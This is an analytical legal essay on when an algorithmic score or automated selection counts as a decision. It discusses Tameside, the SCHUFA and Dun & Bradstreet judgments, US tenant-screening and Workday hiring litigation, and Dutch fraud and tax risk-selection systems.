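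Bock's case is also narrower than it appears. As McNulty explained in 2017, a debtor is entitled to the truth about whether a lawyer's review took place, but not to the review itself.

### The duty to find out

English public law requires more than honesty about the process. The leading case, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977), arose when a newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. The council had little time to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers threatened not to help. The Secretary of State thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

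Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State, in making that order, had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them. Although nobody had dictated the answer to him, he didn't know enough to give one.

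The duty to inquire has limits. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. The duty is heavier when the authority has broader discretion, and perhaps when more is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reads a 2025 judgment as imposing a heavier duty on the government when it detains migrants who show signs of severe mental illness.

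Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry covers officials who rely on AI recommendations. The UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, so Huq would use *Tameside* to ask whether that person had a good enough basis for relying on the system. When AI materially influences a decision, the official would have to look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is required would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relied on the output.

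The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the ordinary standard of review is strict enough for this and suggests a stricter one where AI threatens important interests. Huq thinks the ordinary standard is adequate. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

That seems right for an authority that knows nothing about its system. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's guidance for councils, similarly warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they are. But an authority that has commissioned one respectable test of its system might well satisfy a court, given how much latitude the Richard III judgment allows.

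It is also unclear who must make the inquiry. The benefits officer can't audit the software between claims, so the authority would have to audit it centrally, perhaps once a year. The authority could then know its system well while its officers kept confirming refusals in five seconds. *Tameside* would still require enough information about each claimant, but a challenge based only on the system's reliability would fail.

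### Testing the analogy

These cases suggest an argument about automated recommendations:

1. An official who adopts someone else's recommendation decides properly only if they are free to reject it, consider the case themselves and have enough information to do so.
2. An automated recommendation does the same job as a human adviser's, because it proposes an outcome that the official can accept or change.
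3. Nothing about software justifies asking less of the official.

Therefore, an official who confirms an automated recommendation decides properly only if they meet the same conditions.

Premise 1 combines rules from quite different sources. *Morgan* interpreted a statute that required a full hearing, which many benefit claimants never get. The lawyers' cases were about misleading consumers. The premise is best supported for public officials who have discretion, to whom *Lavender* and *Tameside* apply.

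The word "properly" also matters, because the courts in *Lavender* and *Morgan* set aside what the official had done without treating it as though it had never been a decision. Concluding that the quick officer decided *nothing* requires a further premise, such as the mental-process test that the majority applied in *Pintarich*. The older cases fit better with the view that the officer made a decision, but unlawfully.

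Premise 1 must also allow officials to rely on experts. An officer who accepts a medical report from the authority's own doctor is not acting under dictation. There is a similar case for relying on an expert system. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, has pointed out in a speech that algorithms can notice patterns people miss and sometimes decide more accurately, and an authority with good evidence that its system is accurate surely has more reason to rely on it. But a recommendation to refuse differs from the doctor's report, which still leaves the officer a legal question to answer.

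The main problem with premise 2 is that an official can question a human adviser but not an automated score. If a colleague recommends refusal, the official can ask whether they saw the letter from the claimant's doctor, and the colleague may admit that they didn't. Unlike a score of 87, the colleague can also volunteer a doubt and may face consequences for careless advice.

Software has the advantage that the authority can test it in ways it cannot test a civil servant. The authority can run ten thousand old claims through the system, or change one fact in a claim and see whether the score changes. Such tests could show that the system is right 95% of the time, but the officer would still need to find out whether it is wrong about this claimant.

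These differences don't defeat premise 3. If anything, an official who can't question the source of a recommendation has more reason to look at the evidence. The Secretary of Agriculture lost his case even though he had talked to officials from the bureau that wrote his findings.

The volume of cases is a more serious challenge. *Lavender* concerned one site and *Morgan* one set of fees, while a benefits office may have thousands of claims waiting, and delay also harms claimants. Bock's case involved comparable numbers, and McNulty made no allowance for them. But his ruling depended on what a lawyer's signature implies. If the benefits office wrote, "Our system recommended refusing your claim, and an officer approved this without reading your file," the letter would mislead nobody, so McNulty's reasoning would give the claimant no grounds for complaint. The claimant could still rely on *Lavender*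 if the officer would have confirmed the refusal whatever the file contained.

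## When a score is already the decision

A minister can ask civil servants how they reached a recommendation, but a company that sells credit scores to banks usually keeps its method secret. If a bank rejects nearly everyone with a poor score, the company may have decided a loan application before anyone at the bank reads it. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be a decision in these circumstances, even though the company that calculates it doesn't grant or refuse loans.

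### OQ's loan

SCHUFA gives lenders predictions of how likely people are to repay. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as others in the group have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

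That last point was also a legal defence, because if SCHUFA made no decisions, it arguably didn't owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated ones. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. OQ then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

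The Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be a decision under Article 22. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* explains that companies had until then assumed the article did not apply as long as a person took the last step, as a bank employee did in OQ's case.

The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Where lenders draw strongly on SCHUFA's scores, SCHUFA may therefore calculate them only under one of the exceptions to it. The Wiesbaden court could find only one German provision that might authorise the scoring. It doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, because it regulates the *use* of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

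### The Court's argument

The Court's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A "decision" in Article 22 can be any act that significantly affects a person, even if it doesn't change their legal rights.
2. SCHUFA's software calculates the score automatically from personal data.
3. If a lender draws strongly on the score, calculating it significantly affects the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.
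4. If the score were only a preparatory act, companies could get around Article 22, and people would lose protections that it is meant to give them.

Therefore, calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The text of the GDPR gives premise 1 some support, since Article 22 isn't limited to legal effects and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". But the Court listed the existence of a decision and its significant effect as separate conditions. If a significant effect is enough to make something a decision, the first condition is redundant. A server fault that freezes someone's bank account for a week affects them badly, but hardly anyone would call the fault a decision.

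Unlike a server fault, a score evaluates the person. Bygrave thought that deciding about someone means taking a stance towards them, and "unlikely to repay" is clearly a stance. But Bygrave also thought that a decision should have some binding effect on its maker, and a poor score doesn't commit SCHUFA to anything. If it commits anyone, it commits the bank, and only because of the bank's own habits. The Court did not require the maker to be bound, and on this point its reading seems furthest from the ordinary meaning of "decision".

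Nobody disputed premise 2, but it matters whether the word "solely" applies to the bank's refusal or to the score. If the refusal is the decision, a bank employee's careful review could take it outside Article 22. But the score is produced before the employee acts, so if the score is the decision, nothing the employee does can change whether it was solely automated. Because the Court treated the score as the decision, it never had to ask how closely the employee had looked at OQ's application, or how much human involvement would have been enough.

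The evidence for premise 3 was that lenders' decisions agreed with the score, which doesn't show that lenders relied on it. A bank might refuse almost everyone with a poor score because its staff follow the score. Another bank's staff might examine each application, find the same missed payments that SCHUFA found, and refuse for that reason. Only the first bank is drawing strongly on the score. The Court didn't need to determine which was happening, because the question referred to it already included the condition that the lender drew strongly on the score.

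The finding also covered only poor scores. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a poor score but examines every applicant with a good one, only a poor score settles the outcome.

Premise 4 is an argument from consequences. The Court reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the conditions and safeguards in Article 22, even though its calculation had a large effect on people. OQ would also be unable to get an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would not have to give her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

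This is a good reason to prefer a broad reading if the words allow one, but it doesn't show that they do. The law could also close the gap by treating the bank's refusal as the decision and requiring the bank to get the explanation from SCHUFA. Banks lack the information only because scoring companies withhold it. But no rule clearly required SCHUFA to disclose its method to the bank, and the Court had to work with existing rules.

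### Two lenders and one score

Suppose a scoring agency gives Ana a low score and sends it to two lenders, Northbank and Southbank. Northbank refuses 98% of low scorers and Southbank refuses 55%. Is the score a decision for Northbank but not for Southbank?

On the wording of the judgment, Northbank's score is probably already the decision, because 98% fits "almost all cases". Southbank's 55% doesn't. The Court did not give a percentage, so it is unclear how it would rule on a lender that refused 80%.

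The refusal rate for low scorers is a poor measure on its own, because it doesn't show what would have happened to the same people with better scores. Here are some possible figures, including a second version of Northbank that hardly lends to anyone:

| Lender | Refuses, of 100 low scorers | Refuses, of 100 high scorers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbank | 98 | 10 | 88 |
| Northbank, if very cautious | 98 | 95 | 3 |
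| Southbank | 55 | 5 | 50 |

Northbank is so cautious that it refuses 98% of low scorers and nearly the same share of high scorers, so the score makes almost no difference to anyone's chances. Southbank refuses only 55% of low scorers, but they are eleven times as likely to be refused as high scorers, which is a strong influence by any ordinary standard.

Even the gap of 88 doesn't prove that the ordinary Northbank relies on the score, because low scorers probably have worse finances than high scorers. Northbank could test this by removing the scores from 100 low scorers' applications and asking its staff to assess them. If the staff refused 96, they would mostly have reached the same result without the score. If they refused 40, the score would seem to account for more than half of the usual refusals. The test isn't perfect, since staff who normally rely on the score may read more carefully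 when it is missing.

The 55% figure also doesn't show that anybody at Southbank considers the applications. Southbank might use its own program, which combines the score with the applicant's income and then accepts or refuses the application. The agency's score would no longer determine the result, but Southbank itself would be making solely automated decisions.

The same score can be a decision for one recipient and not for another, because the Court's test depends on what the recipient does with the score. Similarly, a doctor's report that someone failed a medical examination settles the matter at an employer that bars anyone who fails, but not at one that treats the result as one consideration among many.

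The practical difficulties are greater than the logical one. The agency calculates Ana's score once, but if no exception covers a score that determines the result, it might lawfully supply the score to Southbank while having to withhold it from Northbank. An explanation of the score would be the same whichever lender prompted Ana to ask for it. An agency with even one customer like Northbank would probably find it easier to prepare explanations for everyone than to track how each lender behaves.

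Timing is also a problem. If the agency calculates the score on Monday and Northbank refuses Ana on Wednesday, it is odd for Wednesday's events to determine whether there was a decision on Monday. Judging by Northbank's established practice would avoid this, since the practice already existed on Monday. But Ana might be one of the two low scorers in a hundred to whom Northbank lends. The Court's ruling refers to a lender that draws strongly on the score to deal with "that person", which suggests that what happened in Ana's own case counts and that Northbank's practice is evidence of what happened.

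### Becoming a decision-maker because of someone else

It may be unfair for the legal position of a scoring agency such as SCHUFA to depend on how a lender manages its staff. Suppose a lender has bought an agency's scores for ten years, and its staff have always considered each application. The lender then dismisses half of those staff and tells the rest to refuse every applicant with a low score. The agency does nothing differently, but its scores for that lender now fall under Article 22 and may be unlawful.

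One answer is that the agency plays a part in lenders' decisions, since it sells them scores for choosing borrowers and can ask how they use them. It could also add a contract clause forbidding customers to rely too heavily on the score. Such a clause would be easy to write, but a court that looked at what lenders actually did would give it little weight if they still refused every applicant with a low score.

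A regulator could also treat the score as a decision, and order the agency to explain it to Ana, without fining an agency that had no way of knowing what the lender was doing. That would remove most of the unfairness, but the agency would still be unsure which rules it had to follow. This uncertainty is a bigger burden for a small software company with thousands of customers than for a credit agency that deals with the same banks every day.

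The argument from a gap in protection is weaker when only one organisation is involved. The Court stressed that SCHUFA's case had three parties. If the benefits authority runs its own scoring software, it both calculates "refuse, risk 87 of 100" and refuses the claim, so it can explain the score as well as the refusal. The claimant could still argue that the authority shouldn't be able to avoid Article 22 by having an officer press Confirm, but not that the explanation was unavailable because one company calculated the score and another made the decision.

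The rest of the Court's reasoning applies here fairly easily. If officers refuse nearly every claim that the system marks "refuse", and do so because of the score, then the score plays the same role as SCHUFA's did. Even where most officers decide quickly, a careful one might still be able to show, from notes on the file, that the score did not determine a particular claim.

### The test in Austria

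Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, an Austrian court applied it to software that the country's public employment service had developed. The software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into high, medium and low groups. A person's group could affect what help they received, but an adviser could change the classification.

Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban later that year, largely because advisers had the final say. On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. After SCHUFA, the lower court had to consider how far the software's result determined what the adviser did, not just whether the adviser had the final say.

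This is a natural extension of SCHUFA, but it goes beyond that case because the employment service both produced the estimate and used it. The case is also harder to resolve because there was much less practice to examine. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice started from a finding about how the bank behaved, but the Austrian authority had stopped the system before the employment service could put it into full use. A court would therefore have to predict whether advisers will follow the result, based on factors such as their training, their instructions and the time they have for each jobseeker.

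The test is even harder to apply to software that only selects people for closer checks, because the later check may clear them. Such software is the subject of a Dutch dispute over selection tools.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 on what someone in OQ's position is entitled to learn. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer couldn't afford it. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

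The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not, since few people could understand it. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

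This weakens SCHUFA's two original replies to OQ. After the 2023 judgment, a scoring company can't say that it only prepares information when lenders in fact draw strongly on its scores, and the 2025 judgment means that trade secrecy alone doesn't settle the matter. The customer may still have trouble proving how strongly the phone company relied on the score, because the phone company holds that evidence.

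### CoreLogic and the landlord's settings

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but similar disputes arise when people accuse the supplier of a scoring or screening tool of discrimination and the supplier replies that its customer made the decision.

In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, ran Mikhail's details through CrimSAFE, a screening product from CoreLogic. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. Months later Arroyo learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which the authorities there then withdrew. Mikhail moved in more than a year after the refusal.

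Arroyo sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that rejecting people for their criminal records harmed Hispanic applicants more than others. This is a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The trial judge held that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord made the decision. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* urged the appeal court to set that ruling aside.

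In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed with Arroyo about the Act but still ruled for CoreLogic. Judge Menashi wrote that a company can be liable for making housing unavailable even if it isn't the final decision-maker. But the company must have caused the refusal directly, so the harm must come at the first step after what the company did. After CoreLogic supplied its product, the landlord made a series of choices.

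WinnResidential decided which kinds of offence mattered, whether to count charges as well as convictions, and how many years to look back. It decided which staff could see the full record and what message would accompany the result. It also decided whether to investigate further and whether to accept the applicant. Through the message it chose, it told staff to "verify the applicability of these records" and then follow their own screening policies.

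The leasing agent didn't verify anything, and couldn't easily have done so, because WinnResidential had hidden the full records from on-site staff. The company feared that agents who earned commission would be too willing to let people in. The agent saw only that there was a record and told Arroyo that Mikhail had failed. In an earlier case, WinnResidential had said it didn't know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

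It is therefore hard to identify a person who decided Mikhail's application. The executives who chose the settings had never heard of him, and the agent had no information on which to judge him. The Second Circuit didn't need to identify one because it asked which company's choices had led to the refusal, and both the settings and the agent were WinnResidential's.

Arroyo also relied on what American lawyers call the cat's paw theory. Under this theory, an employer can be liable for a supervisor's bias if the supervisor submits false complaints that get an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. The Second Circuit held that the theory applies when the decision-maker acts as a "mere conduit" for someone else. WinnResidential had not been a conduit for CoreLogic's policies because the policies were WinnResidential's own.

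That seems right on the facts the trial judge found, but CoreLogic's role and the landlord's were not fully separate. CoreLogic had sorted the criminal records into categories before the landlord chose among them, and the product's reports had a line headed "lease decision". If CoreLogic had put a minor offence in a serious category, the landlord's rule would have excluded people because of CoreLogic's judgement.

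The output might have counted as a decision under the EU court's test, since the agent plainly drew strongly on "Record(s) Found". But the argument about a gap in protection would have been weaker than in SCHUFA, because WinnResidential had chosen the criteria and could have explained them. Arroyo had also been able to take action against the landlord, which settled with her.

The Second Circuit ruled against Arroyo on all of her claims on 20 February 2026. The opinion, which Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* describes as precedent-setting, binds the federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

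### The SafeRent settlement

A Massachusetts case about another tenant-screening company, SafeRent, looked more promising for the applicants. Mary Louis, a Black woman who paid part of her rent with a government housing voucher, applied for a flat in 2021. The management company turned her down because of her SafeRent score. She offered a good reference from a long-time landlord, but the management company reportedly replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

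If the company could not override SafeRent's score, the score decided the application as soon as SafeRent produced it. The company may have meant only that it would not override the score, but this made no difference to Louis.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the main discrimination claims to go ahead, but the parties settled before trial, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, not to provide scores for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated them. It admitted no wrongdoing, so the case did not establish whether SafeRent or the landlords made the decisions.

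The settlement changed the part of the process that SafeRent controlled. A landlord who receives background information without a score can still refuse someone like Louis, but has to work out a reason.

### Workday and the job applicants

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use. Every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 in the morning and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that nobody had read it.

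Mobley sued Workday, a software supplier, rather than the employers that used its software. American employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents, so he had to explain how Workday could be either. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a ruling on whether the case could continue, Lin (2024) accepted that Workday might be the employers' agent. Employers have traditionally rejected applicants themselves. If they delegate this, the law can treat the other party as an employer too, whether that party uses people or software.

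Judge Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in determining whom to hire. According to Mobley, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than simply carrying out the employers' criteria.

Like the Court of Justice, Lin was worried about a gap in legal protection. Suppose a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The employers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the supplier can't be their agent, nobody would be liable for *intentional* discrimination. The gap is narrower than the one in SCHUFA, since applicants might still bring a disparate-impact claim against the employers, but they would first have to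 discover the pattern, probably by comparing applications to many different companies.

The next dispute in the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) was about what counts as a recommendation. One Workday feature compares an applicant's skills with the job and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said that it didn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin replied that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically, and that a "low" result could count as being denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out which ratings are recommendations, for instance whether "good" is one or only "strong" is.

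That order let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Workday objected that employers used its software in different ways and that some ignored its results. Lin thought the applicants still shared a central question, whether the system put older people at a disadvantage, "regardless of the degree to which particular employers place weight" on its output.

This is nearly the reverse of the SCHUFA test, which depends entirely on how much weight the recipient gives the score. Lin could set aside the question of weight at this stage because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen even to someone who would not have got the job. In the example of the two lenders, a biased score would harm Ana at Southbank as well as at Northbank, because it would lower her chances at both. A court hearing a claim that a score is biased against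 someone may therefore never need to determine whether the score decided their case.

Mobley has not yet proved any of this. In 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let the company appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also allowed claims under California law and the federal disability law to continue. Workday responded that the allegations were false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

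On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to allow wider class actions. Workday described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also says that each customer switches on and configures the features in question. The hearing on the age-discrimination group is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

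Workday's argument about configuration resembles the facts on which CoreLogic won. But the Second Circuit's ruling concerned a different statute and doesn't bind a court in California. CoreLogic also won only after a ten-day trial established what the landlord controlled. If the evidence shows that employers chose the criteria and Workday's software merely applied them, Workday will resemble the spreadsheet company. The comparison with CrimSAFE will be much weaker if Workday's own model determined what made a candidate a "low" match.

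### What the supplier settles and what the user settles

Suppliers and their customers usually settle different questions, though they often argue as if only one of them could have made the decision. SCHUFA settled how much a missed payment should count against someone, and the bank settled what to do with people whose scores were poor. OQ might have got the loan if either had chosen differently, so it would be strange to excuse one because the other was also involved. The SCHUFA judgment is consistent with both having made decisions, since the Court never said that the bank's refusal was not one.

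Who chose the criteria seems the best guide to what a supplier has decided. This explains why the maker of a spreadsheet isn't responsible for an employer's age limit, and it fits the result in CoreLogic. It works less well when a supplier offers customers dozens of settings and leaves them all at sensible-looking defaults. A landlord who never opens the settings page has formally chosen to look back seven years, but in practice has accepted the supplier's choice. A court should ask which settings the customer changed and whether anyone there understood what the settings did.

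A bank can draw strongly on a score whether it designed the score itself or didn't choose the criteria. Its reliance shows that the score had a determining role, but not who should be responsible for what went into it.

SCHUFA runs its scoring for its own purposes and is responsible for it. Many software suppliers, however, only process data on a customer's instructions, and data protection law then places most of the responsibility on the customer. If the benefits office bought its system on those terms, it would normally be responsible for the score as well as the refusal, even if a manager there had set only the threshold of 80. It could not tell the claimant to ask the supplier, and if it did not know how the system arrived at 87, it would have to find out before it could explain the score.

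## Selecting and ranking cases before a person looks at them

A credit score gives a bank something to act on in every case, while other systems only choose which cases staff will look at. Organisations often describe this selection as preparation, because the person who opens the file makes the decision. That description is fair only for the files somebody opens.

### A thousand job applications

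An employer receives 1,000 applications for five jobs. Software compares each application with the job description and rejects 900. A recruiter reads the other 100 carefully and picks five people.

The recruiter decided 100 cases. The employer can truthfully say that it never hires anyone until a person has read their application. But it turned down 995 people, 900 of them without anyone reading their applications.

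So who decided those 900? Not the recruiter, who never considered any of them.

If the filter applies a fixed rule, such as requiring three years' experience in sales, the manager who set the rule decided those cases in advance. If instead the software learned from past hiring which applicants resemble successful employees, and the manager only told it to keep the top 10% of 1,000 applicants, the manager decided how many people to reject, but no person decided which ones. The manager may not even have known what would put someone in the bottom 90%. The employer is still responsible for all 900 rejections.

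Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed arrangements like this in *Is that your final decision?*, a 2021 article on what they call multi-stage profiling. They pointed out that a process can have plenty of human input overall and still be solely automated for some people who go through it. An automated early stage can also rule out results that a person at a later stage might have chosen.

Figures about the later stage can therefore make the recruiter's judgement look more independent than it was. If the software's shortlist counts as 100 recommendations to hire, the recruiter's 95 rejections give an override rate of 95%, even though the recruiter had no chance to override any of the software's rejections.

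Binns and Veale also asked whether an effect's "significance" depends on what the process could do to anyone in it, or only on what it did to a particular person. If potential effects count, the five people who got jobs were also subject to a significant automated decision, since the filter might have rejected them. If only actual effects count, Article 22 covers the 900. The article's reference to effects on "him or her" fits actual effects better. But an employer needs to know whether its process is lawful before running it, when it can't yet tell whom the filter will reject. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

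### Reading from the top

Suppose the software ranks all 1,000 applicants instead of rejecting any. The recruiter starts at the top, has found five good people by number 100, and stops. Nobody reads the application ranked 640th, just as nobody would have if the filter had removed it.

One difference is that the recruiter chose where to stop. A recruiter who had liked fewer of the early applicants might have read 300 applications. The recruiter therefore decided that 900 applications would go unread, but the ranking determined that the one ranked 640th would be among them. If the applicants ranked 40th and 640th had swapped places, the recruiter would have read a different application without doing anything differently.

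The same would be true of an alphabetical list, which hardly anyone would call a decision about the applicants. But unlike an alphabetical list, the ranking puts number 640 low because of what the software has inferred about that person's suitability.

A ranking is also easier to reopen than a filter. If two of the five turn down the job, the recruiter can carry on from number 101, whereas applicants removed by a filter may already have received rejection letters. This matters only if recruiters sometimes carry on. If the employer allows one day for reading and nobody has got past number 100 in fifty vacancies, the ranking works as a filter. An employer that wants to show otherwise could record how far down the list its recruiters read.

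### SyRI and the risk notification

Job applicants want the software to pick them out. In fraud detection it is usually better to go unnoticed. *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) was a Dutch government system for finding possible welfare fraud, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how it worked:

1. Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority agreed on a risk model with the welfare ministry, and sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau.
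2. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the data and compared them with the model.
3. It restored the identities of the people who looked suspicious and sent their records to the ministry.
4. The ministry analysed these records further, using a method it kept secret.

The system produced risk notifications, each marking a person as worth investigating. The government didn't publish the models but gave some examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year. Six organisations sued the state and ran a campaign called "Suspected in Advance".

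In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that a notification had a significant effect on the private life of the person concerned, although it accepted that the notification was not aimed at any legal effect. The authorities could store the notification for two years, the participating bodies could use it for up to twenty months, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it, even if nobody ever investigated the person. The notification still seems preparatory in relation to enforcement, because it did not always lead to an investigation and an authority could not use it as the only basis for enforcement.

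The court held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling therefore supports the view that being flagged can seriously affect someone, but the court did not rule on whether a notification was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The dispute over Dutch tax returns

The Dutch tax administration and its benefits agency also use software to choose which returns and applications an official should check. If a tax return matches none of the selection rules, the software issues an assessment based on the figures in the return. If it matches one, an official may check it before an assessment is issued. One rule picks out people who deduct mortgage costs for the first time, because they often make mistakes. Another uses earlier corrections, fines, payment behaviour and whether many people are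 registered at the same address. When the rules pick out more returns than the staff can handle, the tax administration runs a further automated selection that takes account of staff capacity.

After the SCHUFA judgment, the Dutch finance ministry had reason to worry that selecting a tax return could count as an automated decision with significant effects. Dutch law lets public authorities make automated decisions that their public tasks require, but not if the decisions are based on profiling. The authorities would then have needed a specific law to permit the selection. According to Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, no sector had such a law.

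The ministry received two opinions, which Çapkurt calls diametrically opposed. Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts for the Dutch state, delivered the final version of its *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* in March 2024. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, followed in October with its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*.

The lawyers and the authority agreed that selection is a decision, but disagreed about whether it affects people enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The lawyers thought the GDPR set a low threshold for what counts as a decision, and that the software alone determined who was selected. The authority went further and said that any choice a system makes with consequences for an individual is a decision. It suggested that a Dutch word meaning "act" or "choice" would be better than *besluit*, which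 has a much narrower meaning in Dutch administrative law.

**The lawyers' argument.** Pels Rijcken thought a court would probably find that it does:

1. A person whose return an official checks may have a legal duty to supply more information, and may wait longer for a result.
2. The check makes it more likely that the official finds mistakes, which can cost the person money. It may also lead to checks in later years.
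3. Courts have taken possible later consequences into account when judging how much an automated assessment affects someone.

Therefore, selection for a check probably affects people significantly.

Premise 3 relied partly on SyRI and on a 2023 ruling about the taxi platform Ola, which gave its drivers a "fraud probability score". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the score significantly affected drivers, even though Ola used it only internally and eventually classed the drivers who sued as "not suspicious". A bad score implied a serious accusation and could lead to a driver losing their taxi licence.

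The lawyers argued that using a lawful power selectively can itself have a significant effect. This was their reply to the objection that the tax administration may check anyone, so nobody has a right to go unchecked. They also thought that selection probably had a legal effect, because a return the software doesn't select can go straight to an automated assessment, which settles what the person owes. But they stressed that no court had ruled on a case like this.

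The lawyers looked at what the selection system as a whole might lead to, while the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens assessed each possible result separately.

If the software doesn't select a return, the automated assessment has a legal effect, but the software calculates the amount from the figures in the return. The profile doesn't affect the amount, so the assessment isn't based on profiling and the general Dutch exception covers it.

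If the software selects a return, an official checks whether the suspicion behind the rule is justified in this case. The resulting assessment falls outside Article 22 because the official comes between the automated decision and its serious consequences. In the authority's view, extra questions and some delay are not normally significant effects. It takes the same view of a greater chance that an official finds a real mistake, because the person then pays only what the law requires of everyone in the same position.

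That leaves effects that are separate from the assessment. The authority thought these could be significant if, for example, the system shared the flag with other public bodies, or if being selected one year led to full checks every year after that. It therefore allowed automated risk selection without a specific law only under five conditions:

- the public body has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand
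- it checks periodically for discrimination
- consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement
- selection has no other significant effects automatically
- the person can find out about the selection.

Under the authority's approach, a tax return differs from a job application because a taxpayer whom the software does not select still gets the assessment they asked for, while a job applicant is rejected. But not being selected can also cost a taxpayer money, since a check might have caught a deduction they forgot to claim. The authority partly dealt with this by saying that the software should also look for signs that people have made mistakes against their own interests.

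Çapkurt found parts of the authority's advice hard to reconcile with Article 22, and objected that the advice overlooked the further requirements of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter. That omission matters because legislation can fail under the Convention without any ruling on Article 22, as the SyRI legislation did.

### What the Dutch government did

The government adopted the authority's view. In its December 2024 response, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024), it concluded that no new legislation was needed for selection tools where consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement. Members of parliament had asked for a list of algorithms that might be illegal. The government said that a separate list no longer seemed necessary and that it would rely on its existing algorithm register.

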